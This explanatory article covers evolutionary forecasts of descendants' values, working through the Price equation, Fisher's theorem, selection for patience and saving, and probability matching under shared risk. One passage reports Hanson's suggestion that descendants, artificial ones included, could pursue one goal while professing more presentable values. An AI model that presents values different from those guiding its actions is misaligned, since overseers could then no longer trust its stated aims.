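# Evolutionary Analysis of Long-Run Futures: How Selection Shapes the Values and Traits of Descendants

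## What an evolutionary forecast assumes and how it is calculated

Evolutionary analysis of long-run futures attempts to predict the traits and values of distant descendants by asking which traits would spread if populations kept varying, inheriting traits and competing. Economists, philosophers and futurists have applied it to families, investors, settlers in space and artificial minds. Most of its tools come from population genetics, the mathematical study of how a population's make-up changes over generations, and readers can do the basic calculations by hand.

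In *Evolved Preferences*, a short message to an online discussion list, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) asked the central question: "will our future descendants want what we want?" Hanson reasoned that if people with present-day values dominated a rich future civilisation, people today would probably approve of its choices about space exploration, science and individual freedom, but evolutionary pressure might change those values first.

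Hanson forecasts from competition rather than from what governments, movements or inventors intend, and he bases this choice on a reading of history in *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that plans have altered many details of history, but that competition among species, cultures, empires, towns and firms explains the broad trends better, and that the institutions people build to override competition tend to rot. The post gives no data to support this reading.

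Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a more concrete case, the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would have refused the change if they had been able to choose. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi also gives some counterevidence, noting that certain political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage.

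A trait that is predicted to spread may not be good. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution's past record is reason to expect it to keep producing desirable results. Past progress may have been luck. Observers would find a successful history behind them even if life on nearly every other planet had died out early, so the record cannot show that success was likely. Even if the trend has been reliable so far, it could reverse.

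### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: the members of a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes. A type's fitness is the factor by which it multiplies in one generation or period, and its population share is the fraction of the population it makes up.

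Under Lewontin's conditions, inheritance requires only a correlation between parents and offspring, which either DNA or culture can produce. The conditions also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than either can use, their relative numbers will still change if one divides faster, even though neither takes food from the other.

The conditions can therefore hold outside biology. Farming is a custom that children learned from their parents, and the communities that practised it grew faster. Firms differ in their routines, keep them from year to year, and expand or fail according to their profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 remark that the reasoning behind a firm's profits does not matter to its survival, so a lucky firm survives just as a shrewd one does. For software, Harris (2026),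 in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats programs as the parents of the successors they write, and the computing power that humans allot to those successors as fitness.

*The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), an essay the population geneticist George Price wrote in about 1971 and that was published after his death, defines selection even more broadly, as any process in which the amount of each thing that comes through is non-randomly related to some property of the thing. This includes Mussorgsky's choice of which pictures at an exhibition to set to music, and at what length. The definition is useful for mathematics but too broad for forecasting, because it includes one-time choices, whereas long-run change requires gains that build on earlier gains.

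A thought experiment in Arthur (2026), *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, shows how much keeping earlier gains speeds up a search. A lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and someone tries one setting a second. Spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years to spell a given phrase. Keeping each correct letter once it appears cuts the time to about ten minutes. If correct letters slip too often, the search becomes random again, and Arthur calls the rate at which this happens the error threshold. Arthur also argues that selection can work without reproduction where some states persist longer than others, as in an aspen grove that spreads by cloning itself. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that grows for a century without founding another.

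A forecaster also has to say exactly which trait descendants inherit. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021) predicted that descendants, biological or artificial, would come to value having more descendants, simply and abstractly, wherever the environment allows enough selection. In *More On Evolved Values*, on the same blog, Hanson partly withdrew this prediction. Part of an agent may pursue that goal while the conscious part, which presents the agent to others, professes whatever values make a good impression. Selection can therefore favor one goal in what agents do and another in what they say they want.

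### How a small difference in growth changes shares

Suppose two types breed true, and that type A grows at a constant rate a and type B at a constant rate b. After t years the ratio of A to B is the starting ratio multiplied by e^((a − b)t). Only the difference between the rates matters. If A starts at share p, the time it needs to reach share q is

T = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / (a − b).

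Suppose A grows at 2.0 percent a year and B at 1.9 percent. To go from 1 to 99 percent of the population, A must raise its ratio to B from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, and dividing it by the difference in growth rates, 0.001, gives about 9,190 years. If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, the answer is about 9,370 years.

| Share of the faster type | Years from the start (continuous growth) |
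|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 2,400 |
| 50% | 4,600 |
| 90% | 6,800 |
| 99% | 9,190 |

The minority would remain small for the first two thousand years. The time is inversely proportional to the gap, so a gap of one percentage point would produce the same change in about 920 years. The change can be much faster in populations that reproduce quickly. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the mutant would go from 1 to 99 percent of the RNA in about 52 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so neither would have gained on the other.

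The percentages in the example cannot be literal growth rates for very long. A population growing at 2 percent a year for 9,190 years would multiply by about 10⁸⁰, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation of shares still holds if limits on growth reduce both populations by the same proportion, because their ratio stays the same. If a limit affects one type more than the other, it changes the gap between their growth rates. The formula also assumes steady rates. When a shared risk strikes a whole lineage at once, the formula should instead use the average logarithm of that lineage's growth factor.

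### The Price equation

Growth rates alone are enough for a forecast only if offspring always belong to their parents' type. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) introduced a more general treatment, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it in a few lines.

Let qᵢ be the share of type i among the parents, wᵢ its fitness, zᵢ its value for some trait, and w̄ the average fitness. The descendants of type i make up the share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation, and their average trait value is zᵢ′. The label i always refers to the parents, so qᵢ′ includes offspring who no longer resemble type i at all. The change in the population's mean is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits it in two:

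Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

Putting in the expression for qᵢ′ gives the usual form, with Δz for the difference between offspring and parent:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. This covariance between fitness and the trait is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. Frank stresses that it covers everything the first term leaves out, including mutation, imperfect teaching, a new source of food, and a lightning strike.

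If half of a population has a trait (z = 1) and fitness 1.2, and the other half lacks it (z = 0) and has fitness 1.0, average fitness is 1.1. The covariance of fitness and the trait is the mean of their products, 0.6, minus the product of their means, 0.55, or 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045, so selection raises the trait's mean from 0.50 to about 0.545. If only 90 percent of the offspring of trait-bearers keep the trait, the second term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1)/1.1, or about −0.055, and the mean instead falls to about 0.491, despite the trait's 20 percent fitness advantage.

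Frank quotes critics who call the equation empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield say it is a tautology that fools people into thinking they have built a model, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank, who used the word "tautology" before these critics did, agrees that the equation is true by construction, but replies that much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in a more revealing form. The critics are right, as Frank grants, that the equation covers only one step of a forecast. Forecasting the next step requires the new fitnesses and the new rate of copying failure, which have to come from a model of families, markets or machines.

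### Fisher's theorem

Fitness can itself play the part of the trait. If there is no mutation, so that offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the second term vanishes and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. Harris derives the result:

change in mean fitness = Var(w)/w̄.

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. In the worked example, the variance is 0.01 and mean fitness rises from 1.100 to 1.109. This result is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. The result depends heavily on the no-mutation condition. If 10 percent of offspring lose the trait, mean fitness in the same population falls to 1.098.

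Fisher probably meant his theorem to cover only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes. Price (1972) argues for this reading in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* and argues that the theorem holds generally when read this way. Fisher counted all other influences as "environment", including climate, crowding, rival species and interactions between genes. Selection always adapts a population to the conditions of an instant earlier, but those conditions then change. Price concludes that actual mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. It cannot rise for long in any case, or the species would overwhelm the earth. Neither reading supports the popular idea that evolution makes populations steadily fitter.

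Mutation can let a type with a lower fitness peak outcompete one with a higher peak. Harris reviews a standard model in which offspring scatter at random around their parents' genotype. Suppose a space of two genetic dimensions has two separate fitness peaks, one with height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, and another with height 1 that is ten times as wide. The formula Harris gives implies that a population on the tall peak multiplies by about 0.76 each generation and one on the low peak by about 0.90, because most offspring of parents on the tall peak land outside it. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

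### Equilibrium, and three claims that forecasts merge

An evolutionary equilibrium is a mix of traits that selection no longer changes and that the population returns to after a small disturbance. When copying is imperfect, selection may still favor some traits at equilibrium, but losses in transmission cancel its effect. An earlier article in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), treats this balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission as a general pattern.

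The worked example has such an equilibrium. Suppose the fitnesses stay at 1.2 and 1.0, trait-bearers keep losing 10 percent of their offspring to the other type, and no one newly acquires the trait. Its share then falls from 50 percent and levels off at 40 percent. If it started at 10 percent, it would rise to the same level. With a loss of 5 percent it would settle at 70 percent, and with a loss above about 17 percent it would disappear. Bostrom thinks present-day humans are nowhere near equilibrium, since hardly anyone tries to maximise their number of offspring by donating to sperm or egg banks.

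Forecasts often confuse three claims that this example distinguishes. The first is that selection favours a trait, which means that its bearers multiply faster now, so the covariance is positive. Selection favours the trait in the example at every step, including those when its share falls.

A trait takes over if its share approaches 100 percent. Harris proves that this happens if the number of bearers has a higher long-run growth rate than the number of non-bearers. This is a much stronger requirement than an advantage in one generation, because it depends on what the bearers' descendants are like. In the example, both groups end up growing at the same rate, and neither takes over.

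A trait that spreads may not last, because the conditions that favored it can change. Farming, for example, took over most of the world, but industry then transformed the farming societies. Harris distinguishes a trait whose share eventually stays above some fixed floor from one that keeps collapsing and recovering, and some populations do cycle without settling. Assadi argues that when technology changes quickly, no set of institutions keeps its advantage long enough to sweep the population. With a gap of 0.1 percentage points, a sweep would require the gap to favor the same institutions for about 9,200 years, almost as long as farming has existed. Assadi expects selection to have that long only if technological change slows down or stops.

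## Households in a Malthusian economy: selection for patience and work

Economists have looked to preferences, mainly about how much to save for children and how hard to work, to explain why some households in poor farming economies have higher fitness than others.

Economic theory usually takes preferences as given. The anthropologist Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, argued that because economists knew little about preferences, they made their assumptions as mild as possible, which protected the theory from contrary evidence without helping it predict more. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, trace the idea that natural selection could explain preferences to the economists Gary Becker and Jack Hirshleifer, who proposed it in 1976 and 1977. Much of the later work concerns patience, because most economic models of choice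 over time need a discount rate, the rate at which an agent values a benefit less for each year of delay.

### Family lines that save and work

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled family lines competing in a Malthusian economy, where population grows until income per head falls to what reproduction requires. Each line inherits its own preferences about consuming, saving and working, and lines that can consume more per head raise more surviving children. At equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People then follow the golden rule of saving, which maximizes steady consumption per head. They act as if they were adding up the per-head well-being of all generations without discounting any.

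An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person who works with k units of capital, such as tools and livestock, produces √k units of output a year and must replace the 5 percent of the capital that wears out. Consumption, √k − 0.05k, is highest at k = 100, where the person produces 10, replaces 5 and consumes 5. A family that discounts the future at 5 percent a year stops adding capital at k = 25 per person. Each member then produces 5, replaces 1.25 and consumes 3.75.

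If people need to consume 4 to replace themselves, the patient family grows and the impatient one shrinks. As patient families fill the land, crowding lowers everyone's productivity, and growth stops when the patient families consume exactly 4, just enough to replace themselves. If crowding affects both types in the same proportion, the impatient families consume only 3 at that population density and continue to die out.

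A family that builds up its capital from 25 to 100 has to consume less for some years, and it will probably raise fewer children then. This loss happens once, while the added capital lets every later generation consume more, so the family's long-run growth rate rises. This happens only if the family survives the lean years and the environment stays stable enough for the later gains to arrive.

In a growing population, each generation also has to equip its additional members, and the discount rate that selection favors equals the population growth rate. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few percent a year.

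Selection acts on preferences for leisure in the same way. It favors working until the reproductive gain from another hour's consumption equals the loss from having less time for rest and child care. In Collins's account of the paper, a harsh environment makes extra consumption more valuable and keeps the population sparse, so selection favors people who work more. Their extra labor makes capital more productive, so selection also favors saving. Hansson and Stuart suggested that this might explain why people in regions with harsh winters were the first to escape the Malthusian condition. Collins points out that some of these regions later became densely populated, which the model does not predict for harsh places. Reconciling the two might require that preferences formed when people first settled there and have changed little since.

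*Consumption and fitness* (Collins, 2011) identifies two further assumptions. Consumption has to increase reproductive success, and families have to be able to keep their savings and pass them on. If raiders regularly take the harvest, the grain a family stores may feed other people's children instead of its own. Collins also reports that Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, while some Asian countries come closer to it. These low saving rates are weak evidence against the model, because the countries are no longer Malthusian and their richer families do not reliably have more children. But they count against the idea that people today still carry golden-rule preferences from a Malthusian past.

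### A discount rate from kinship

Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. Rogers instead assumed sexual reproduction and asked when a gene would spread if it made people give up a little of their chance of survival now to improve their own or a relative's chance later.

Three quantities decide the answer. The first is r, the relatedness of the two people, which is 1 if they are the same person, 1/2 for a parent and child, and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. Reproductive value, v, is the number of future births expected from a person of a given age, with later births discounted for population growth. The last is the population growth rate, p, which matters because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. If the benefit arrives after τ years, the gene neither spreads nor declines when

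cost × v(giver) = benefit × r × v(receiver) × e^(−pτ).

Rogers assumed that human time preferences are at evolutionary equilibrium. People should then be indifferent to any exchange that leaves their fitness unchanged.

Suppose a mother can help her daughter one generation from now, when the daughter will be as old as the mother is today. Their reproductive values at that age are the same and cancel out. Since r is 1/2, the benefit has to be 2e^(pT) times the cost, where T is the length of a generation. Money lent at a continuous interest rate i grows by a factor of e^(iT) over the same period. Setting the two equal gives

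i = (ln 2)/T + p.

Human population growth was close to zero for most of history, so p is negligible. A generation in Taiwan in 1906 was 28.9 years, which gives a rate of ln 2 / 28.9, or about 2.4 percent a year. Rogers considered this reasonably close to observed long-term real interest rates. Benefits to grandchildren give the same annual rate, because they count for a quarter and arrive after two generations.

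If a woman keeps the benefit for herself, r is 1, so the factor of one half does not apply. Her reproductive value still falls with age because she has fewer fertile years left, so extra safety at 40 protects fewer future births than extra safety at 20. Rogers calculated discount rates from birth records of nineteenth-century Mormons in Utah and a life table with a life expectancy of about 45 years. He assumed that each delayed benefit would go to the woman herself or one of her descendants, whichever would most increase her genetic contribution to later generations. The table shows his rates for a woman of 20 and the value she would place on a benefit of 1 arriving at the end of each interval.

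| Age interval | Discount rate per year | Value at age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 5.9% | 0.74 |
| 25–30 | 5.0% | 0.58 |
| 30–35 | 1.2% | 0.55 |
| 35–40 | 0.7% | 0.53 |

Most of the discounting happens in the first ten years. Children should discount benefits over the next five to ten years slowly, young adults very quickly, and older adults at rates in between. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should use a rate of roughly 2 percent. Surprisingly, changing life expectancy from 20 to 80 years made little difference to the results. A stationary population with more deaths must also have more births, and the higher birth rate makes survival more valuable.

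Rogers cited the high crime rates of young adults and studies in which college students discounted the future quickly while people near retirement did not. These patterns fit the prediction but could have other causes. Students, for example, usually expect their incomes to rise, which gives them an economic reason to want money now.

### Objections to the 2 percent figure

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, support Rogers's general method but argue that the interest rate does not follow from it. Suppose a mother saves to give to her daughter when the daughter reaches the mother's present age. She has to wait 20 years if she had her daughter at 20, and 30 years if she had her at 30. With no population growth, the formula gives 3.5 percent for the first mother and 2.3 percent for the second, and a single market interest rate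 cannot equal both. At 3 percent, for example, the first mother should not save for this gift at all, and the second should save more. Most of these gifts will therefore be at an extreme, often zero, and gifts of zero do not determine the interest rate.

To show this, Robson and Szentes built an example in which people live for up to three periods and have income only at age two. Selection leads parents to give resources to their newborns, who save them for one period, but parents make same-age gifts only if the return on saving is high enough. The implied discount rate depends on both the factor of one half and the survival benefit of extra resources at two different ages. The problem remains when population growth is zero and the interest rate adjusts to the amount saved.

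They also found a mistake in how Rogers used reproductive value. His measure treats all children as equally valuable, but a child who receives more resources is more likely to survive and reproduce. In their example, his measure leads to too little saving. Rogers also left out the possibility that the recipient dies before the benefit arrives.

A later article, *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev 2012), questioned whether sexual reproduction makes people impatient. In its model, parents divide resources between their own survival to the next period and the survival of their newborns. Because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, sexual parents keep more for themselves than asexual parents do. But staying alive is also an investment in the future, so sexual reproduction may make people more patient. The direction of the effect depends on what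 else parents can do with the resources.

Their model still supports a difference between age groups, but for a different reason from Rogers's. Young adults whose resources are increasing will have more to give their children later, so an extra unit is worth more to them now than it will be later. The reverse is true for older adults whose resources are decreasing. The age pattern therefore has better theoretical support than the figure of 2 percent.

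### Mortality, catastrophes and measured rates

A simpler model without gifts to children gives a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality, because someone who delays having a child may die first, and meanwhile the rest of the population grows. Robson and colleagues mention that birds, which predators kill less often than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, invest more in maintaining their bodies and raising their young. This difference may reflect birds' lower mortality.

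For humans, this model gives discount rates that seem too low. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates that annual mortality during human evolution ranged from 1 percent at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty, with almost no population growth. Some studies of people today find discount rates of 12 to 20 percent. Robson and Samuelson show that shared risks, such as epidemics and severe winters, can account for part of the gap. If these risks affect all ages equally, the discount rate that selection favors is higher than population growth plus average mortality.

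Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, estimate the size of this effect. They assume that women between 15 and 45 have a 15 percent chance each year of giving birth to a daughter, a figure based on the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering. With no deaths before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5 percent a year. Long-run growth must have been close to zero, so deaths must have offset this increase. Ordinary mortality offsets 2 percentage points, and a 1 percent annual chance of a catastrophe that only 3 percent of people survive offsets the remaining 3.5, because 0.01 × ln(0.03) is about −0.035.

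In this example, a person has only about a 3 percent chance of dying in a given year, but the selected discount rate is 5.5 percent. If a woman has a child now instead of next year, the child's line gains a year of growth. Deaths during that year reduce the child's line and the mother's chance of having a child later by the same proportion, so they do not affect the comparison. By waiting, she therefore forgoes the full 5.5 percent by which the population would grow in a year without deaths.

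The catastrophe in the example would happen about once a century. Robson and Robalino argue that such events could easily be missing from the geological record, and they cite a genetic study that found that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. That study supports the possibility of a very severe collapse, but a single collapse in a million years doesn't support a rate close to one per century.

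Robson and Robalino look for the origins of saving among hunter-gatherers. They argue that although hunter-gatherers could store little food, adults gave large amounts of it to children, who became productive much later. If age groups share food freely, the division that maximises population growth is the one a person with Robson and Robalino's discount rate would choose if borrowing and saving were possible. The argument therefore requires transfers to children but not a credit market.

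A rate of about 5 percent would cover most estimates from outside the laboratory, but many experiments find higher rates. Robson and Robalino suspect that some of these results arise because participants find the choices hard to think about. They also discuss a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which Swedes were among the most patient and Egyptians were relatively impatient. Their theory predicts less patience where ancestors had high mortality and high fertility, but they leave the historical comparison for future research. Selection could also have favored an ability to adjust patience to local conditions, in which case differences between countries today might be weak evidence about inherited preferences.

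Stefanski and Trew (2024), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, use selection to explain why interest rates have been falling for centuries. They point out that patience varies between people, persists from parents to children and goes together with higher fertility. In their model, fitted to data, the resulting increase in patience is enough to explain the fall. If they are right, the main assumption of Rogers's calculation, that human preferences have been at equilibrium, is false. Their result depends on patient people continuing to have more children.

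### Patience without sexual reproduction

For descendants who reproduce by copying themselves, r is 1 instead of 1/2, so (ln 2)/T disappears from Rogers's formula. This leaves i = p, the same result that Hansson and Stuart obtained for genetically identical offspring. In a population that is not growing, a benefit to a copy ten generations later would count as much as an equal benefit to the original today, whereas with sexual reproduction it counts for only 1/1,024 as much.

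In 1997, Hanson predicted from this difference that descendants would be very patient. He expected that people would become better at exchanging information by means other than sexual reproduction, and that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would then prevail. Selection among investors, whose wealth can also grow without sexual reproduction, similarly tends to favor patience.

However, copying does not guarantee a low discount rate. If a population of copies doubles every year, p is ln 2 per year, and a benefit delayed by one year counts for half. That is as much discounting in one year as Rogers found in a human generation. Such growth cannot continue for long, but the discount rate would stay high while it lasted. Mortality and shared risks would still affect the discount rate. And if sex increases patience, as it may in the model of Robson and colleagues, removing it could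 make descendants less patient.

Ageing is another reason to value the future less. In a comment on *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, an Overcoming Bias post that used the factor of one half to explain financial returns, a reader argued that people give to their children instead of their future selves mainly because they themselves will be old. The reader added that this would also be true of an asexual species that aged. Copies would escape this source of impatience only if they did not age.

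The Overcoming Bias post also considers cultures, religions and firms, which can last for centuries and pass on their traits without sexual reproduction. If the factor of one half were the only obstacle, such groups should already be saving enough to push financial returns down towards economic growth rates, but returns have stayed well above them. Hanson's preferred explanation is that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to make long-term plans or to stop the people who manage their savings from stealing or wasting them. Cultures do invest for the long run in some areas, such as when religions teach children and seek converts. On this account, a patient lineage also needs the secure savings that Hansson and Stuart assumed.

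## Lineages and investors that face shared risks

A patient lineage whose savings are safe from raiders can still lose everything in one drought or epidemic. When such shared risks are large, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth takes over, even if it has fewer offspring on average than its competitors. The same mathematics applies to investors, because wealth also grows by multiplication.

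Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains the effect with two families. In one, a parent has two offspring who each have two, making four grandchildren. In the other, a parent has three offspring who each have one, making three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier family ends up larger because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

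A lineage's size is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each generation, so the logarithm of its total growth is the sum of the logarithms of those factors. If each generation's conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution, the law of large numbers implies that this sum, divided by the number of generations, approaches the average logarithm of the growth factor. A lineage with a higher average logarithm than its rivals therefore outgrows them in the long run, and the ratio of its size to theirs grows exponentially.

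### Matching the odds

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, study this in a model in which each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between two actions, a and b. In the simplest version, the environment makes one of the actions succeed for everyone and the other fail for everyone. Individuals that chose the successful action have m offspring, and the rest have none. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of choosing a, so in a large lineage a fraction f of the members chooses a. If a succeeds with probability p, the lineage's average log growth per generation is

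ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The table compares four lineages, assuming that a succeeds 70 percent of the time and each success brings two offspring. The last column shows how large a lineage of 100 would be after ten generations in which a succeeded seven times and b three times.

| Share choosing a | Average offspring | Average log growth | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
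| 70% | 1.16 | 0.082 | 228 |
| 90% | 1.32 | −0.071 | 49 |
| 100% | 1.40 | extinction | 0 |

The lineage that chooses *a* 90 percent of the time has more offspring on average than the one that chooses it 70 percent of the time, yet it shrinks. It grows by a factor of 1.8 when *a* succeeds but falls to a fifth of its size when *b* succeeds, so one success for *b* cancels the gains from almost three successes for *a*.

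Its average of 1.32 offspring is correct but is a poor guide to what usually happens. After 100 generations, the average size over all possible histories is more than a trillion times the starting size, while a typical lineage has shrunk to less than a thousandth of where it started. A few histories with unusually many successes account for nearly all of the average.

A lineage that always chooses a has the most offspring on average, 1.4, but dies out the first time b succeeds. It has a 2.8 percent chance of lasting ten generations and less than a 0.1 percent chance of lasting twenty.

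Log growth is highest when f equals p, which here means choosing *a* 70 percent of the time. Psychologists call this behavior probability matching. Smaller departures from it are less harmful, and with these numbers a lineage grows as long as it chooses *a* between 50 and about 86 percent of the time.

The lineage that eventually grows largest may trail others for a long time. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, where their young survive if it is sunny, or on a plateau, where they survive if it rains. The chance of sun was 75 percent, and each animal that chose the right site had three offspring. Five lineages started with ten members each. After 13 generations, the lineage that always nested in the valley had 15.9 million members, about 500 times as many as the lineage that matched the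 odds by nesting there 75 percent of the time. Then it rained, and the valley lineage died out. After 25 generations, the matching lineage had 174 million members, while a lineage that chose the valley 90 percent of the time had 7.2 million.

Individuals that take the action less likely to succeed seem to sacrifice themselves. In the 70 percent example, they have 0.6 offspring on average instead of 1.4. Brennan and Lo mention that some biologists have interpreted such behavior as a form of altruism, while another has proposed a different measure of fitness. If fitness means an individual's expected share of the next generation, the two actions are equally fit. When b succeeds, a matching population shrinks to 0.6 of its size, so each newborn makes up a larger part of it. Relative to the size of the population, the expected contribution is 0.7 × 2/1.4 = 1 for someone who chooses a and 0.3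 × 2/0.6 = 1 for someone who chooses b.

Exact matching depends on wrong choices leaving no offspring. Brennan and Lo show more generally that a lineage gains from mixing only if each action sometimes does much better than the other. If individuals that chose wrongly in the 70 percent example still had one offspring, always choosing a would give the highest log growth, about 0.485. If they had half an offspring on average, the best share choosing a would be 83 percent. Forecasters using this model therefore need to estimate how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how often they happen.

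### Lost growth as relative entropy

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show that the log growth a lineage loses by failing to match its environment equals relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how badly a set of expectations fits the true frequencies of events. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of each event's true probability to its expected probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. The result is zero if the expectations are exactly right, positive if they are not, and infinite if an event that can happen has an expected probability of zero.

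In the two-action model, the lineage's behavior takes the place of expectations. Choosing a 90 percent of the time would be right in an environment where a succeeded 90 percent of the time. Where it succeeds 70 percent of the time, the relative entropy is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154.

This is the difference between the log growth rates of 0.082 and −0.071 in the table, apart from rounding. Small mismatches reduce growth only slightly because the loss increases roughly with the square of the mismatch. A lineage loses about 0.006 per generation if it chooses a with probability 0.75, and about 0.028 if it chooses a with probability 0.80.

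A larger loss also makes a better lineage spread faster, as a larger gap between steady growth rates does. If one individual in a million matched the odds and the rest chose action a 90 percent of the time, Lo and Zhao's formula for very rare lineages implies that the matching lineage would need about 90 generations to become common. The model has no mutation, so selection could never produce a matching lineage if nobody matched the odds at the start. Inherited learning would remove this obstacle, as would the self-directed search that Lo and Zhao model for AI agents.

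The formula for lost growth also applies to gambling. In 1956, John Kelly studied how fast a gambler's money grows over repeated bets. A gambler who divides all the money among the possible outcomes gets the highest long-run growth by betting on each in proportion to its probability. Economists call this the Kelly rule. Using the wrong probabilities reduces log growth by the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the ones used.

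Brennan and Lo report that the economist Paul Samuelson objected to the rule as advice, because maximizing log growth is best only for people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Someone who cares more about avoiding losses could reasonably choose slower growth. This objection has less force against an evolutionary forecast, which predicts what lineages will become common, whether or not they are satisfied with their results. But it leaves open whether real investors will follow the rule, and selection can favor the rule only if some of them do.

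### Risks that strike individuals separately

Suppose instead that each individual faces a separate draw, so that a can succeed for one and fail for its neighbor. In a large lineage, good and bad luck average out within each generation, so the lineage multiplies by almost exactly its average number of offspring per member. Always choosing a is then the best behavior, with log growth of ln 1.4, or about 0.336, compared with 0.148 for choosing it 70 percent of the time.

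The same difference affects attitudes to risk. Brennan and Lo compare having three offspring for certain with an even chance of two or four. If everyone in a lineage gets the same result, the gamble is worse, because 2 × 4 is less than 3 × 3. To match the long-run growth of three for certain, it would have to offer two or 4.5 offspring, an average of 3.25. The extra quarter of an offspring is an evolutionary risk premium. A lineage could do better if half its members took the improved gamble and half took the certain three. It would multiply by 2.5 in bad generations and 3.75 in good ones, and 2.5 × 3.75 is 9.375, slightly more than 9.

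When risks are independent, the original gamble is as good as the certain three, and selection favors behavior close to risk neutrality, which means caring only about the average. Small populations are an exception because individual luck does not fully average out in them.

Most real risks are partly shared. Frank uses the correlation between the results of individuals of the same type, which is 1 if they all succeed or fail together and 0 if their results are independent. When two types are equally common and average reproduction is close to one, selection favors the type with the higher value of

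average offspring − (correlation × variance)/2.

A bold type might average 1.02 offspring with a variance of 0.10, and a cautious type 1.00 with a variance of 0.02. If members of each type always share the same fate, the bold type scores 0.97 and the cautious type 0.99. If the correlation is only 0.1, the bold type scores 1.015 and the cautious type 0.999. Selection favors the bold type whenever the correlation is below one half. Forecasting whether descendants will be cautious or bold therefore requires evidence about how closely their fates are linked, for example by a shared climate or, among similar AI systems, a shared flaw.

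Frank warns that the rule of choosing the highest long-run multiplicative average "misleads as often as it helps," partly because it leaves out these correlations and partly because competition gives rare types an advantage. A common type's good years also raise the average it competes against, which a rare type's good years hardly change. Large fluctuations still tend to eliminate one type if everyone competes in a single population, but if competition takes place separately in many locations with independent conditions, the fluctuations average out and both types can persist.

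Independent risks also make populations grow faster. Brennan and Lo calculate that, with a 60 percent chance of success, a population facing independent risks would grow 17.6 percent more per generation than one facing shared risks, and would be about 3,300 times as large after 50 generations. Over time, most individuals would live where risks are independent, even if none had looked for such places.

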